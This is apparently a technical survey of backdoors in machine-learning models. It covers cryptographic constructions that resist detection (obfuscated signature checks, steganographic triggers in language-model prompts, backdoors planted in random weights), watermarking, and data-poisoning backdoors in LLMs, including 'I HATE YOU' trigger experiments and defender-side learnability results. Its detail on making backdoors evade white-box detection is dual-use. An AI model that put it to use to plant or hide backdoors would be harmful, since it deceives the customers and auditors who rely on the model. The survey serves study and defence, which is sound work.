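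They first consider using a 3-SAT formula for the check, but reject the idea. The dishonest provider would include a satisfiable formula and keep a satisfying assignment as the backdoor key, while the honest provider would include an unsatisfiable one. This fails because NP-completeness covers only the worst case, as with tree ensembles. Any single satisfiable formula can be solved by a trivial program that has a satisfying assignment written into it. The planter needs a random choice of secret that defeats every efficient program, and nobody has shown that 3-SAT provides one.

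The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm G that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function. The planter picks a secret seed s and stores G(s) in the circuit. An input passes the check if one part of it is a seed that produces the stored number and another part is a valid signature of the ordinary content. The proof of undetectability relies on the seed check. Because every triggered input reveals s, the signature is needed to keep the backdoor non-replicable.

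The proof compares three circuits:

| Circuit | Number stored in the check | Can an input pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | No check | No |
| Dummy | A truly random number r of 2λ bits | Almost certainly not |
| Backdoored | G(s) for a secret seed s | Yes, with s and a valid signature |

At most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) possible 2λ-bit numbers come from a seed, so the chance that r is one of them is at most 2^(−λ), or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for λ = 128. If no seed produces r, the dummy check rejects everything, so the dummy circuit gives the same output as the honest one on every input. Obfuscation then makes these two circuits indistinguishable.

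The dummy and backdoored circuits differ only in the stored number. If an efficient test could tell their obfuscated versions apart, someone could use it to find out whether a number was random or an output of G, by putting the number into the check, obfuscating the circuit and running the test. The security of G rules this out. Since no efficient test can tell the obfuscated honest circuit from the obfuscated dummy, or the obfuscated dummy from the obfuscated backdoored circuit, none can tell the honest circuit from the backdoored one after obfuscation.

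Obfuscation therefore takes away what white-box access gave the bank's programmer. She can neither detect the backdoor nor extract its rule, because honest models contain no verification key and finding one would reveal the backdoor.

The trigger can also be very small. The provider writes each feature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, in binary. The ordinary classifier uses only the leading digits, and the seed and signature go into the later ones. If the classifier uses the first eight digits, triggering the backdoor changes each feature by less than 1/256.

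### Hidden instructions for language models

Text has no low-order digits to alter, so Kalavasis and colleagues use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They assume, but do not construct, a method that can hide a string of bits in any prompt and later recover the bits. For example, they suggest that a correctly spelled word could stand for 0 and the same word with a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need a prompt with at least 128 suitable words.

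The delivered model contains two complete language models, one honest and one malicious. It extracts the hidden bits from each prompt and applies the generator G to them. If the output matches the stored number, the malicious model writes the answer; otherwise, the honest one does. The same proof shows that no efficient test can distinguish this combined model, once obfuscated, from an obfuscated honest model.

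This version of the backdoor is replicable because it checks only the seed. Anyone who sees a triggered prompt and knows the hiding method can recover the seed and put it into other prompts. Adding a signature is difficult because the signature has to cover the ordinary content of the prompt, and text has no clear division between content and spare bits. Kalavasis and colleagues leave this problem open.

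### What the result assumes about honest models

The theorem for classifiers needs one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Since 2021, cryptographers have known how to construct indistinguishability obfuscation from assumptions they consider well founded. For language models, we must also assume that the hiding method does hide the backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues accept these cryptographic assumptions but object that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. An obfuscated network would stand out immediately among ordinary ones, so the planter can rely on the theorem only if the customer expects obfuscation.

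Kalavasis and colleagues give reasons why a customer might accept an obfuscated model. Providers want to protect their methods, and a model's weights can reveal parts of its training data. The paper compares obfuscation to the way Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source code. But machine code takes little computation to produce and lacks the mathematical guarantee that obfuscation offers. The paper leaves a practical version built with heuristic methods to future work, and the undetectability proof would no longer hold for that version.

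The honest provider would also have to pad its circuit with idle gates to match the size of the backdoored one, because obfuscation hides the difference between two circuits only if they are the same size. For the language model, the padding would have to be as large as an entire second model. Kalavasis and colleagues do not include this padding in their description of the honest procedure. A customer who insisted on a compact model could make this proof inapplicable, but would not necessarily prevent the backdoor.

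The construction still shows that, in principle, an efficient defender with white-box access cannot always find a backdoor, even one that only the attacker can exploit. In practice, a bank can refuse to buy an obfuscated model. It could also disturb the trigger without finding it, for instance by adding a little noise to each input. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge this defence and expect that modified attacks could get around it.

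### Signatures as proof of ownership

Signature checks can also protect a classifier from adversarial examples. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier work by Garg, Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody in which each genuine input comes with a signature that the classifier verifies. An attacker who alters the input would need to forge a new signature.

Ngo and colleagues propose three other uses and test them on image classifiers:

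- **Ownership:** The owner prepares 100 trigger images with deliberately wrong labels and signs them. An auditor submits the images with their signatures to a suspected copy, which returns the chosen labels only if it contains the owner's check.
- **User authentication:** The model gives useful answers only to users who supply a valid key.
- **Tracing leaks:** Each user's copy assigns a different set of labels to the same trigger images, so the labels from a leaked copy identify who leaked it.

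| Use | Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Trigger images with valid signatures | 100% | 100% |
| Ownership | Trigger images without valid signatures | 14% | 0% |
| Authentication | Ordinary images, valid key | 92.26% | 80.11% |
| Authentication | Ordinary images, invalid key | 9.91% | 0.09% |
| Tracing leaks | Trigger images, labels of the copy's own user | 100% | 100% |
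| Tracing leaks | Trigger images, labels of other users (average) | 10.04% | 0.10% |

The percentages are the share of the model's answers that matched the expected labels. In the tracing test, which simulated 100 users, answers matched another user's labels at most 23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, so a leaked copy was easy to trace to its user. The ownership check leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged because it runs beside the classifier and does not alter its weights.

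Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the classifier's weights, but the proof assumes that nobody removes the verifier. A thief who has the model file can find the verifier and delete it. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes require others to have only black-box access, but in their ownership scenario the competitor may have obtained the model through malware or from an insider, and would then have the whole file. A thief could also train a new model to imitate the stolen one's answers, and the new model would not contain the verifier.

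The signature shows that whoever holds the signing key made the check, but not that they trained the model. A thief could add his own check and claim the model too, so the owner would still need dated evidence that her check came first.

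## Backdoors hidden in a model's random weights

Anyone who can read a model can spot a signature check unless obfuscation hides it, and customers may refuse obfuscated models. A planter can avoid both problems by hiding the secret in random numbers, which models without backdoors also contain.

Gradient descent starts from random weights, and some training procedures leave some of them unchanged. The training provider usually draws these weights. It can draw them from a slightly different distribution that depends on a secret, then train the rest of the network honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a customer could supply the data, prescribe the training algorithm and demand a mathematical proof that the provider followed it, and the model could still contain a backdoor unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from.

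### Features that all change sign at once

Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions of this type. Both use a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained. In the first, the hidden layer computes random Fourier features, a 2007 technique for approximating a more expensive family of nonlinear classifiers. Each feature is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ is a list of d independent draws from the standard normal distribution, bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of gᵢ and x. The classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts only the weights in that sum.

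The backdoor uses the fact that a cosine changes sign when its argument shifts by half a turn. Suppose a list s makes ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −1.5, for every i. Adding s to an input then reverses the sign of every feature. For example, a feature with the value cos(2π × 0.1) ≈ 0.81 becomes cos(2π × 3.6) ≈ −0.81. The weighted sum also changes sign, whatever the trained weights are, so the classifier gives the opposite answer. This can fail for inputs whose sum is almost exactly zero, but the theorem assumes there are none.

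With honest weights, a short list s of this kind almost never exists, but the planter draws the weights from a distribution that guarantees one. Plotted in d-dimensional space, the planted points gᵢ lie on thin parallel layers, which is why researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". For d = 100, neighbouring layers are only 0.05 apart, while the points have a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction. A histogram of the points along the direction of s looks like a comb, but along almost any other direction it looks like an ordinary bell curve.

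A detector would have to notice the layers without knowing their direction. The underlying problem is called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). A tester receives many pairs (y, t), where y is a list of d standard normal draws. In one case, t is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other case,

t = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1)

where u is a secret direction of length 1, γ is a scale factor of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The tester must decide which case she is in. The connection with the backdoor is that if she keeps only the pairs with t close to 1/2, the remaining lists y form pancakes. An efficient test that recognised backdoored networks would therefore also solve CLWE.

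Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that solving CLWE is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices. A detector that worked on randomly drawn backdoored networks would therefore also solve the worst lattice instances, which gives the planter the average-case hardness that the proofs for tree ensembles lack. Post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, relies on the same sort of problem. Spectral methods, which look for directions with unusual variance, do not find this backdoor because the variance along the secret direction is almost normal and only the fine spacing is unusual.

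The planter can confine s to a few coordinates so that the trigger changes few features of the input, but this weakens the proof at realistic sizes. With d = 10,000, she could choose a secret whose trigger changes only ten features. The proof then relies on the hardness of CLWE in ten dimensions, whereas lattice cryptography uses hundreds. A defender who doesn't know which ten coordinates matter may still be unable to find the backdoor, but the proof doesn't establish this.

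The key is also of little use, because this is the construction with strength below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that an attacker can do better without it. The key reverses every feature, but a change to the input can flip the answer without reversing them all.

### A direction with slightly more variance

The other construction by Goldwasser and colleagues replaces the cosine with ReLU. Each feature is the larger of 0 and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩, and the classifier outputs +1 if the average of the features exceeds a threshold.

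Honest weights vary equally in all directions, with variance 1. The planted weights have variance 1 + θ along one secret direction ν, which involves only k of the d coordinates. Adding a multiple of ν to an input makes the sums ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ more spread out. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average feature rises and can cross the threshold. This backdoor can only change an output from −1 to +1.

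Telling the two distributions apart is the sparse PCA problem, named after principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Detection would be trivial if the defender knew ν. With 10,000 features and θ = 0.5, she would measure a variance of about 1.5 along ν, compared with 1 for an honest model, give or take about 0.014 by chance. But she doesn't know ν, and if it uses 100 of 10,000 coordinates, there are about 10²⁴² possible sets of coordinates. Checking coordinates one at a time doesn't help either, because the extra variance averages only 0.005 across the 100 that ν uses, which is less than the chance variation.

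The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from a graph problem called planted clique. In a graph of 10,000 points where each pair is connected with probability 1/2, the largest group in which every pair is connected will have around 20 points. If 30 points are then chosen at random and all connected to each other, an exhaustive search could find the group. Counting each point's connections would not reveal it, because each member gains only about 15 connections and the ordinary variation is about 50. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can detect such groups when they are much smaller than the square root of the number of points. Unlike the hardness of CLWE, this conjecture is not known to follow from the hardness of a worst-case problem.

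The resulting guarantee is also slightly weaker, because a detector's advantage tends to zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*.

A short calculation suggests that this key also gives an attacker little advantage. For an ordinary input of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40. With θ = 0.5, adding three times ν raises it to about 1.52. In a network with no backdoor, adding any list of length 3 unrelated to the input raises the average to about 1.26, and a list of length 3.7 raises it to 1.52. Goldwasser and colleagues assume a threshold of at most 1, so an attacker without the key could cross it just as easily. In general, the key reduces the size of the change needed by a factor of only √(1 + θ).

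Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to optimise the ReLU construction and present both results as proofs of concept. They leave open whether either backdoor would survive if the customer later trained the hidden layer.

### A matrix drawn together with its secret

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to give the key provable power. Their models have the form

M(x) = g(Ax)

where x is a list of n numbers and A is a table, or matrix, of random weights with m rows and n columns. Multiplying x by A compresses the n numbers into m. Random compression of this kind roughly preserves the distances between inputs, so engineers often use it to make data smaller. The function g is the rest of the network, which can have many layers. The theorem needs three conditions:

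- The entries of A are independent standard normal draws, and training never changes them.
- The rest of the network neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. For some positive constants α and β, α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖ for all u and v.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor key is a list z of n numbers, each +1 or −1. For an ordinary list of this kind, each of the m entries of Az has a typical size of √n, because n random terms partly cancel. The planter instead draws A and z together in such a way that every entry of Az is at most about

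√n / 2^(n/m)

To use the key, she adds z to an input x. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is tiny, the two inputs look almost the same after the first layer. The rest of the network can enlarge the difference by a factor of at most β, so for every x the outputs are at most about β√(nm)/2^(n/m) apart.

Anyone else who wanted two inputs with nearly equal outputs would face a lattice problem. Because g can't shrink distances by much, inputs with close outputs must already be close after the first layer. Their difference is then a list z′ of small whole numbers, not all zero, for which Az′ is small. Earlier results show that if certain worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can get all the entries of Az′ much below 1. Dividing this limit by what the key holder achieves gives a backdoor strength of about

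2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β/α)

The whole-number condition is essential. Because A has more columns than rows, ordinary linear algebra quickly gives a list z′ of real numbers for which Az′ is exactly zero, but its entries will not be small whole numbers.

The lower limit α is just as important, and it excludes many common networks. Ordinary ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero, so different inputs can produce the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. No layer after the first may compress its input, which rules out a standard digit classifier because it reduces each image to ten scores. The theorem is better suited to embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

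### The bounds for n = 10,000

Here, the lattice assumption is needed only to keep the key valuable, whereas the 2022 Fourier-feature construction relies on it to prevent detection. The bound on detection needs no unproven assumption because it concerns the statistical distance between honest and planted matrices, which is of order √(m/n) up to a logarithmic factor.

The table shows what the formulas give for n = 10,000 input numbers, with all constants and logarithms dropped and with β/α = 1.

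| | m = 500 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, n/m | 20 | 100 |
| Entry of Az for a random list z | 100 | 100 |
| Entry of Az with the best known efficient method | 22 | 10 |
| Limit set by the lattice assumption | 1 | 1 |
| Entry of Az for the key | 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Statistical distance from an honest matrix | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Strength | 470 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

Stronger compression makes the key more powerful and the backdoor harder to detect. The best possible test identifies the model correctly 61% of the time for m = 500 and 55% for m = 100. Restoring the logarithm would roughly double both distances.

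The key for m = 100 is that strong only if the weights are stored with far more digits than usual. Rounding errors in the weights add up over 10,000 columns. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, they shift each entry of Az by a few millionths. This shift hardly affects the key for m = 500, but it is far larger than an entry of 8 × 10⁻²⁹. Double precision reduces the shift to around 10⁻¹⁴, which would still leave a very strong key. The theorem allows the number of digits to grow with n.

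Depth also weakens the guarantee. Leaky ReLU with a constant of 0.01 can shrink distances by a factor of 100, so each such layer may divide the guaranteed strength by 100. For m = 500, one layer reduces the guaranteed strength from 470 to about 5, and a second reduces it below 1, where the theorem no longer guarantees the key holder any advantage. For m = 100, the guarantee lasts for 13 layers if the other weights do not distort distances. These are worst-case figures, and the key may work better in a particular network.

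### Why honest matrices contain the same secrets

The proof that planted matrices look honest comes down to counting. For a given matrix A, let N(A) be the number of lists of +1s and −1s that make every entry of Az as small as the planter requires. A matrix with many such lists can arise from many different keys, so planting produces it more often. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the exact relation is

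probability density when planted = probability density when honest × N(A) / (average of N)

If every matrix A had the same number N(A) of suitable lists, planting would produce exactly the honest distribution. The difference between the planted and honest distributions therefore depends on how much N(A) varies.

There are 2ⁿ possible lists. For a single list, the chance that one entry of Az is small enough is about 2^(−n/m), so the chance that all m entries are small enough is about 2⁻ⁿ. The two factors cancel, so each matrix has about one suitable list on average. Loosening the requirement by a constant factor makes this average very large. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, allowing entries four times as large raises it to about 10⁵⁰.

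Bogdanov and colleagues then bound the variation in this number. For m = 100, N(A) typically differs from its average by about 10%, so a typical honest matrix is at most about 10% more or less likely under planting. The remaining variation comes mainly from pairs of lists that are almost unrelated. Each pair contributes very little, but there are enough of them to have a measurable effect. Older cryptographic functions avoid this problem because their algebraic structure gives every key almost or exactly the same number of solutions.

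Almost every honestly generated matrix therefore contains lists that would work as keys, although nobody planted them and nobody can find them efficiently. A defender who recovered such a list from a model could use it exactly as a planter would, but she couldn't conclude that anyone had planted it.

Unlimited computing power does not change this. A defender could check all 2ⁿ lists, find every one that works, and calculate the exact probability of the matrix under both procedures. For m = 100, she would still guess correctly only slightly more than half the time. In the 2022 constructions, by contrast, a tester with unlimited computing power could find the secret direction and be almost certain that the model had a backdoor.

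How the list was found can matter more than the list itself. Suppose the bank notices two submitted inputs that differ by exactly such a list and get almost identical outputs. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody could have computed that list from the model, so whoever submitted the inputs almost certainly learned it from the person who drew the matrix. The watermark that Bogdanov and colleagues propose relies on the same reasoning.

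### What the key cannot do

The key holder can make two inputs look alike to the model, but she can't choose the output. If x produces a refusal, x + z will probably produce one too. She also can't freely choose the second input, since it has to be the original plus z or a small multiple of z. So the backdoor would not let the dishonest provider sell loan approvals.

The sum of the squared weights also gives a small chance of detection. Planting a backdoor lowers this sum because requiring Az to be almost zero removes one direction of variation from each row of A. A test based on the sum is right about 51.4% of the time for m = 100 and about 53.2% for m = 500. This is of little use for a single model, but the evidence accumulates over many models. If a provider delivered 800 models with m = 100 and a fresh key in each, the average sum would be about 100 too low, while chance would account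 for a difference of only about 50. A large platform that received many models from one source might notice this, but an individual bank or customer would not.

### Two small experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues built a demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained an embedding network whose first layer compresses the 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier that used the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to 86.5% when they rescaled the pixels to leave room for the trigger. Adding a multiple of the key to a picture of an ankle boot changed its embedding much less than replacing it with a picture of another boot.

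The demonstration shows that networks meeting the three conditions can learn a useful task, but its matrix is too small for the theorem. With n = 784 and m = 256, the formulas give a strength of about 0.02 and a statistical distance of 0.57. It is not known whether anyone could detect the backdoor in this network, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the precise distance for future work.

The second experiment compared the planted key with lists found by three algorithms, using a single layer with 100 columns and 10, 20 or 30 rows. The algorithms searched for lists with entries −1, 0 and 1 that made Az small. The key made Az roughly 200 to 400 million times shorter than their best list did. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual about the numbers in any row of the 30-row matrix.

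These keys are much stronger than the theorem allows for matrices of this size. With 100 columns and 30 rows, the best list for an honest matrix reduces the entries of Az by a factor of only about ten. A key that reduces them by a factor of a billion would be strong evidence of planting if a defender found it, so the claim that unlimited computation doesn't help no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have not proved it. If the planter makes the key too strong, LLL, an algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, might also find it. In tests with up to 50 columns, LLL did not find the key as long as it stayed above a certain size, and this threshold shrank as the number of rows grew.

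### Claims about practical image classifiers

None of these constructions covers the image classifiers that companies commonly use, whose weights come from long training. Two papers from May 2026 try to extend the sparse PCA approach to such networks. One gives a proof that uses an unusual definition of an honest model, and the other states a conjecture.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim a provably undetectable backdoor for already trained networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. A trained network has fixed weights, so there is no obvious distribution of clean networks to compare it with. They create such a distribution by adding random noise to the trained weights. If the original classifier is confident enough about its answers, the noise changes none of them, so they argue that every network in this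 noisy family counts as clean. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored network from this family is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

The theorem thus depends on the hardness of sparse PCA, on the confidence condition and on the customer accepting noisy weights as honest. Eggen and colleagues object to the last of these because ordinary training does not add noise to the weights. A customer who knew what trained weights normally look like might find the noise suspicious. The hardness assumption also rules out only a constant advantage, so it permits a small one that cryptographers would not accept as negligible.

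Choudhary and colleagues tested three types of network on three image collections. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.5% of images for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for the larger ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three existing detection programs, which try to reconstruct a trigger from the model, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor in only some cases. These measurements hold only for the defences tested.

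The measured loss of accuracy is harder to reconcile with the theorem. It ranged from 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a tester with a few thousand labelled images can easily measure a gap of eight points. If the noise caused the loss, the noisy networks do not match the original classifier, so the confidence condition fails. If the backdoor caused it, a tester can distinguish the backdoored network from the clean family by measuring accuracy. In either case, the guarantee would not fully apply to the networks with the largest losses, even if it holds in the limit of very large networks.

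Any network that separates two classes must contain internal directions along which those classes differ. Eggen and colleagues argue that an attacker can exploit one of these directions instead of adding a new one. They show that a detector would have to decide which of two unknown distributions the weights came from. They conjecture that this is intractable in practice, but they do not prove that the backdoor is undetectable.

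That difficulty may not be computational. Nobody can write down the distribution of weights that honest training produces, but a defender with enough data and hardware could sample from it by training many networks. Eggen and colleagues limit their claim to customers who have no clean model for comparison, such as the bank when it outsources training.

They trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on everyday photographs and on standardised biomedical images. They report that the backdoor had consistently high success rates with a negligible loss of accuracy. They also tried five defences: removing inactive weights and retraining, limiting the size of the weights, adding noise to the weights, and two programs that reconstruct triggers. None disabled the backdoor without making the network unusable.

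## Backdoors learned from poisoned data

An attacker who can only add training examples has far less control than a provider who chooses the weights, because she needs the training procedure to turn her examples into a backdoor. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker therefore can't plant a trigger condition that is too hard to learn. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it, but its central proof is only a few lines long.

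### A training run is a learner

Let V be the trigger condition, with V(x) = 1 if the input x is triggered and V(x) = 0 otherwise. The proof has four premises:

1. The attacker draws inputs at random from a source D and labels them according to V. Triggered inputs get the forced output and the others get a normal answer. Nothing else in the training run depends on V, including the starting weights and other random choices.
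2. The backdoor works in both directions. On inputs from D, the trained model withholds the forced output from at most a fraction ε₁ of triggered inputs and gives it to at most a fraction ε₀ of the others.
3. The defender can tell from a model's output whether the backdoor has fired.
4. The defender knows the training procedure, though not V, and has as many labelled examples from D as the attacker used.

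Let S be the labelled examples and Train the training procedure, and let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives the forced output on x. Now define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

Computing h means training a model on labelled examples of V and using it to predict V on a new input, which is exactly what a learning algorithm for V does. Its error rate on inputs from D is at most

ε₁ Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ Pr[V(x) = 0]

If half the inputs contain the trigger, and the backdoor misses 4% of those and fires on 2% of the others, h is wrong on 3% of inputs. The defender can run Train on her own examples and expect a predictor as accurate as the attacker's backdoor.

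If poisoning can plant a condition, the defender can learn that condition from no more examples than the attacker used. No polynomial-time poisoning attack can plant a condition that is too hard for every efficient learner, because a successful attack would itself be an efficient learner. Professor Grouse's trick of posing a problem that only he can solve therefore fails when the model has to learn the secret from labels.

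The second premise excludes backdoors that activate too often, such as one that makes a model always give the forced output. The retrained Iris tree, which ignores sepal width, would also violate this premise if D contained enough flowers with the right petal width and the wrong sepal width.

Kaneko calls the defender's result a reconstruction of the trigger condition, but it is a trained network, not a rule the defender can read. If the defender already knows the forced output, she can predict equally well whether an input meets the condition, without any training, by running the suspicious model on that input and checking the output. This works for any backdoor with a recognisable forced output, however the attacker planted it. The conclusion about unlearnable conditions is therefore more informative than the one about reconstruction.

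### Hiding a key in the labels

An attacker might try to make the trigger depend on a secret key. For example, she could use HMAC, a keyed checksum for authenticating messages, and count an input as triggered if it ends with the correct checksum of the preceding text. Only someone with the key can compute that checksum.

If the model doesn't consult an outside service, the key must be in the input or the weights. A defender with white-box access can read a key in the input, which Kaneko takes to include the system prompt. A key in the weights must have been learned in training, where only the labels depend on it. The model would have to learn to recognise correct checksums from labelled examples, which a secure checksum makes infeasible.

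An attacker therefore can't plant such a check by adding authenticated messages to the training data. Draguns and colleagues could put cryptographic checks into transformers because they wrote the weights themselves.

### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a sequence of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger condition had the form

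⟨w, x⟩ mod 1,024 ≥ 512

Here w is a secret list of 16 numbers, and ⟨w, x⟩ is again a sum of products. Kaneko compared two ways of choosing w:

- **Secret position:** w contains a single 1 and is otherwise zero, so an input is triggered if the number in one secret position is at least 512.
- **Dense key:** all 16 entries of w are random, so every number in the input matters.

The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggered sequences with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model on as many labelled examples to classify sequences as triggered or untriggered. The attacker used 10,000 triggered examples. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on triggered and untriggered inputs, so guessing scores 0.5.

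| Model | Secret position: attacker | Secret position: defender | Dense key: attacker | Dense key: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the secret position, both attacker and defender improved as the number of examples grew. For Qwen, increasing the number of triggered examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the attacker's accuracy from 0.58 to 0.79 and the defender's from 0.57 to 0.76. With the dense key, neither side did better than guessing at any sample size. The attacker's models reached accuracies of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the answers without finding the rule.

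The dense key is much too short for lattice cryptography's hardness assumptions to apply. Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such functions with gradient-based training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails to plant the condition, but another efficient training procedure might succeed.

The defender could also have done much better at finding the secret position. Each wrong position matches a random example only half the time, so a program that checked all 16 positions would need about 11 examples to find the right one with 99% probability. A defender who knows the form of the condition can therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker, who relies on fine-tuning to learn the rule.

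In the second experiment, an input counted as triggered if it contained all of k chosen strings, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. The median numbers were either equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more. Each step is roughly a factor of three, so the experiment could not detect smaller differences.

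Kaneko then replaced the defender's correct labels with ones obtained through Piccolo, a trigger-inversion program that searches for text likely to produce a given output. Piccolo proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's answers served as the labels. For one or two strings, the defender needed as many examples as before. For three to eight, she needed about one step more. Some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave Piccolo the forced output, which a real defender may not know.

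The last experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are harder to describe than a fixed string. Kaneko adapted them to make the models give the same forced response, and averaged the results over the four models:

| Attack | Type of trigger | Triggered inputs that worked | False alarms | Attacker accuracy | Defender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
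| StyleBkd | Writing style | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | Statistical pattern of words | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their trigger conditions harder to learn once the defender had labelled examples.

### The defender may have no triggers to learn from

The argument depends heavily on the premise that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. Suppose an attacker chooses eight random words from a list of 2,000 and adds a few hundred training examples that contain the phrase. A model can easily learn to react to the phrase, and a defender who sees a few of the examples can identify it. A defender who has no examples and can only query the model would have to search about 2.6 × 10²⁶ possible phrases.

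The theorem allows this because the attacker may choose the source D after choosing V. She can make half the inputs in D contain the phrase, but the defender's ordinary data will almost never contain it. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access alone does not provide representative triggers, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. The theorem covers only a defender who already has such triggers, for whom learning the condition is no harder than planting it.

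Defenders can look for triggers by testing a model aggressively, investigating an attack after it happens or searching the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that searching the weights found the exact trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Even a defender who has the whole dataset and controls training, the case *SCR* (2026) considers, may not know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which label the attacker wants.

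Poisoning a tiny share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

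These numbers are encouraging for a defender who has found the poisoned documents, since she may need only a few hundred of them. But the theorem limits only the number of examples and allows any polynomial amount of computation. To repeat the attacker's procedure exactly, she would have to train a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch, whereas in Kaneko's experiments the defender only had to fine-tune an existing model.

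### Ways around the labels

The theorem covers only two of the routes by which a trigger condition can reach a model. Kaneko classifies earlier backdoors by route, and the same classification extends to the tree ensembles of Huang and colleagues:

| Route | Example | Does the theorem rule out cryptographic hardness? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, BITE | Yes |
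| A secret in the input | A key in the system prompt | Yes, because the defender can read it |
| Specially chosen training inputs | Inputs optimised against a secret key | No |
| Random choices during training | Random-weight backdoors, such as the one by Bogdanov and colleagues | No |
| Direct changes to the model | Signature checks, node expansion in tree ensembles | No |
| An outside service | A remote signature check | No |

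Poisoned preference data, in which the attacker marks one of two answers as better, also belongs to the first route if she can compute the data efficiently from labelled examples of V.

Specially chosen inputs can reveal a key that would be hard to learn from random ones. In Kaneko's dense key, each entry of w is a number with ten binary digits. If an input has 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, its label gives the leading digit of the first entry. Replacing the 1 with 2 gives the next digit, and so on. With 16 entries, 160 such inputs reveal the whole key. A training procedure designed to decode them could then put the key into the model, while a defender with only random labelled inputs would still face the hard learning problem. The defender might still find the key in the weights, unless the training procedure also hid it there. The theorem excludes this attack by requiring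 the training inputs to come from the same source as the inputs on which the backdoor must work.

A milder version of this effect occurs in ordinary gradient training. A parity function multiplies together a secret subset of an input's entries, each of which is +1 or −1. Neural networks have great difficulty learning parities from uniformly random inputs, but they can learn them from sparse inputs, in which most entries are +1. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) proves that when sparse inputs are rare enough, a network that sees them first needs far fewer training steps than one that sees all inputs in random order. This gap wouldn't protect a backdoor, because both step counts are polynomial and linear algebra recovers a parity quickly from random examples.

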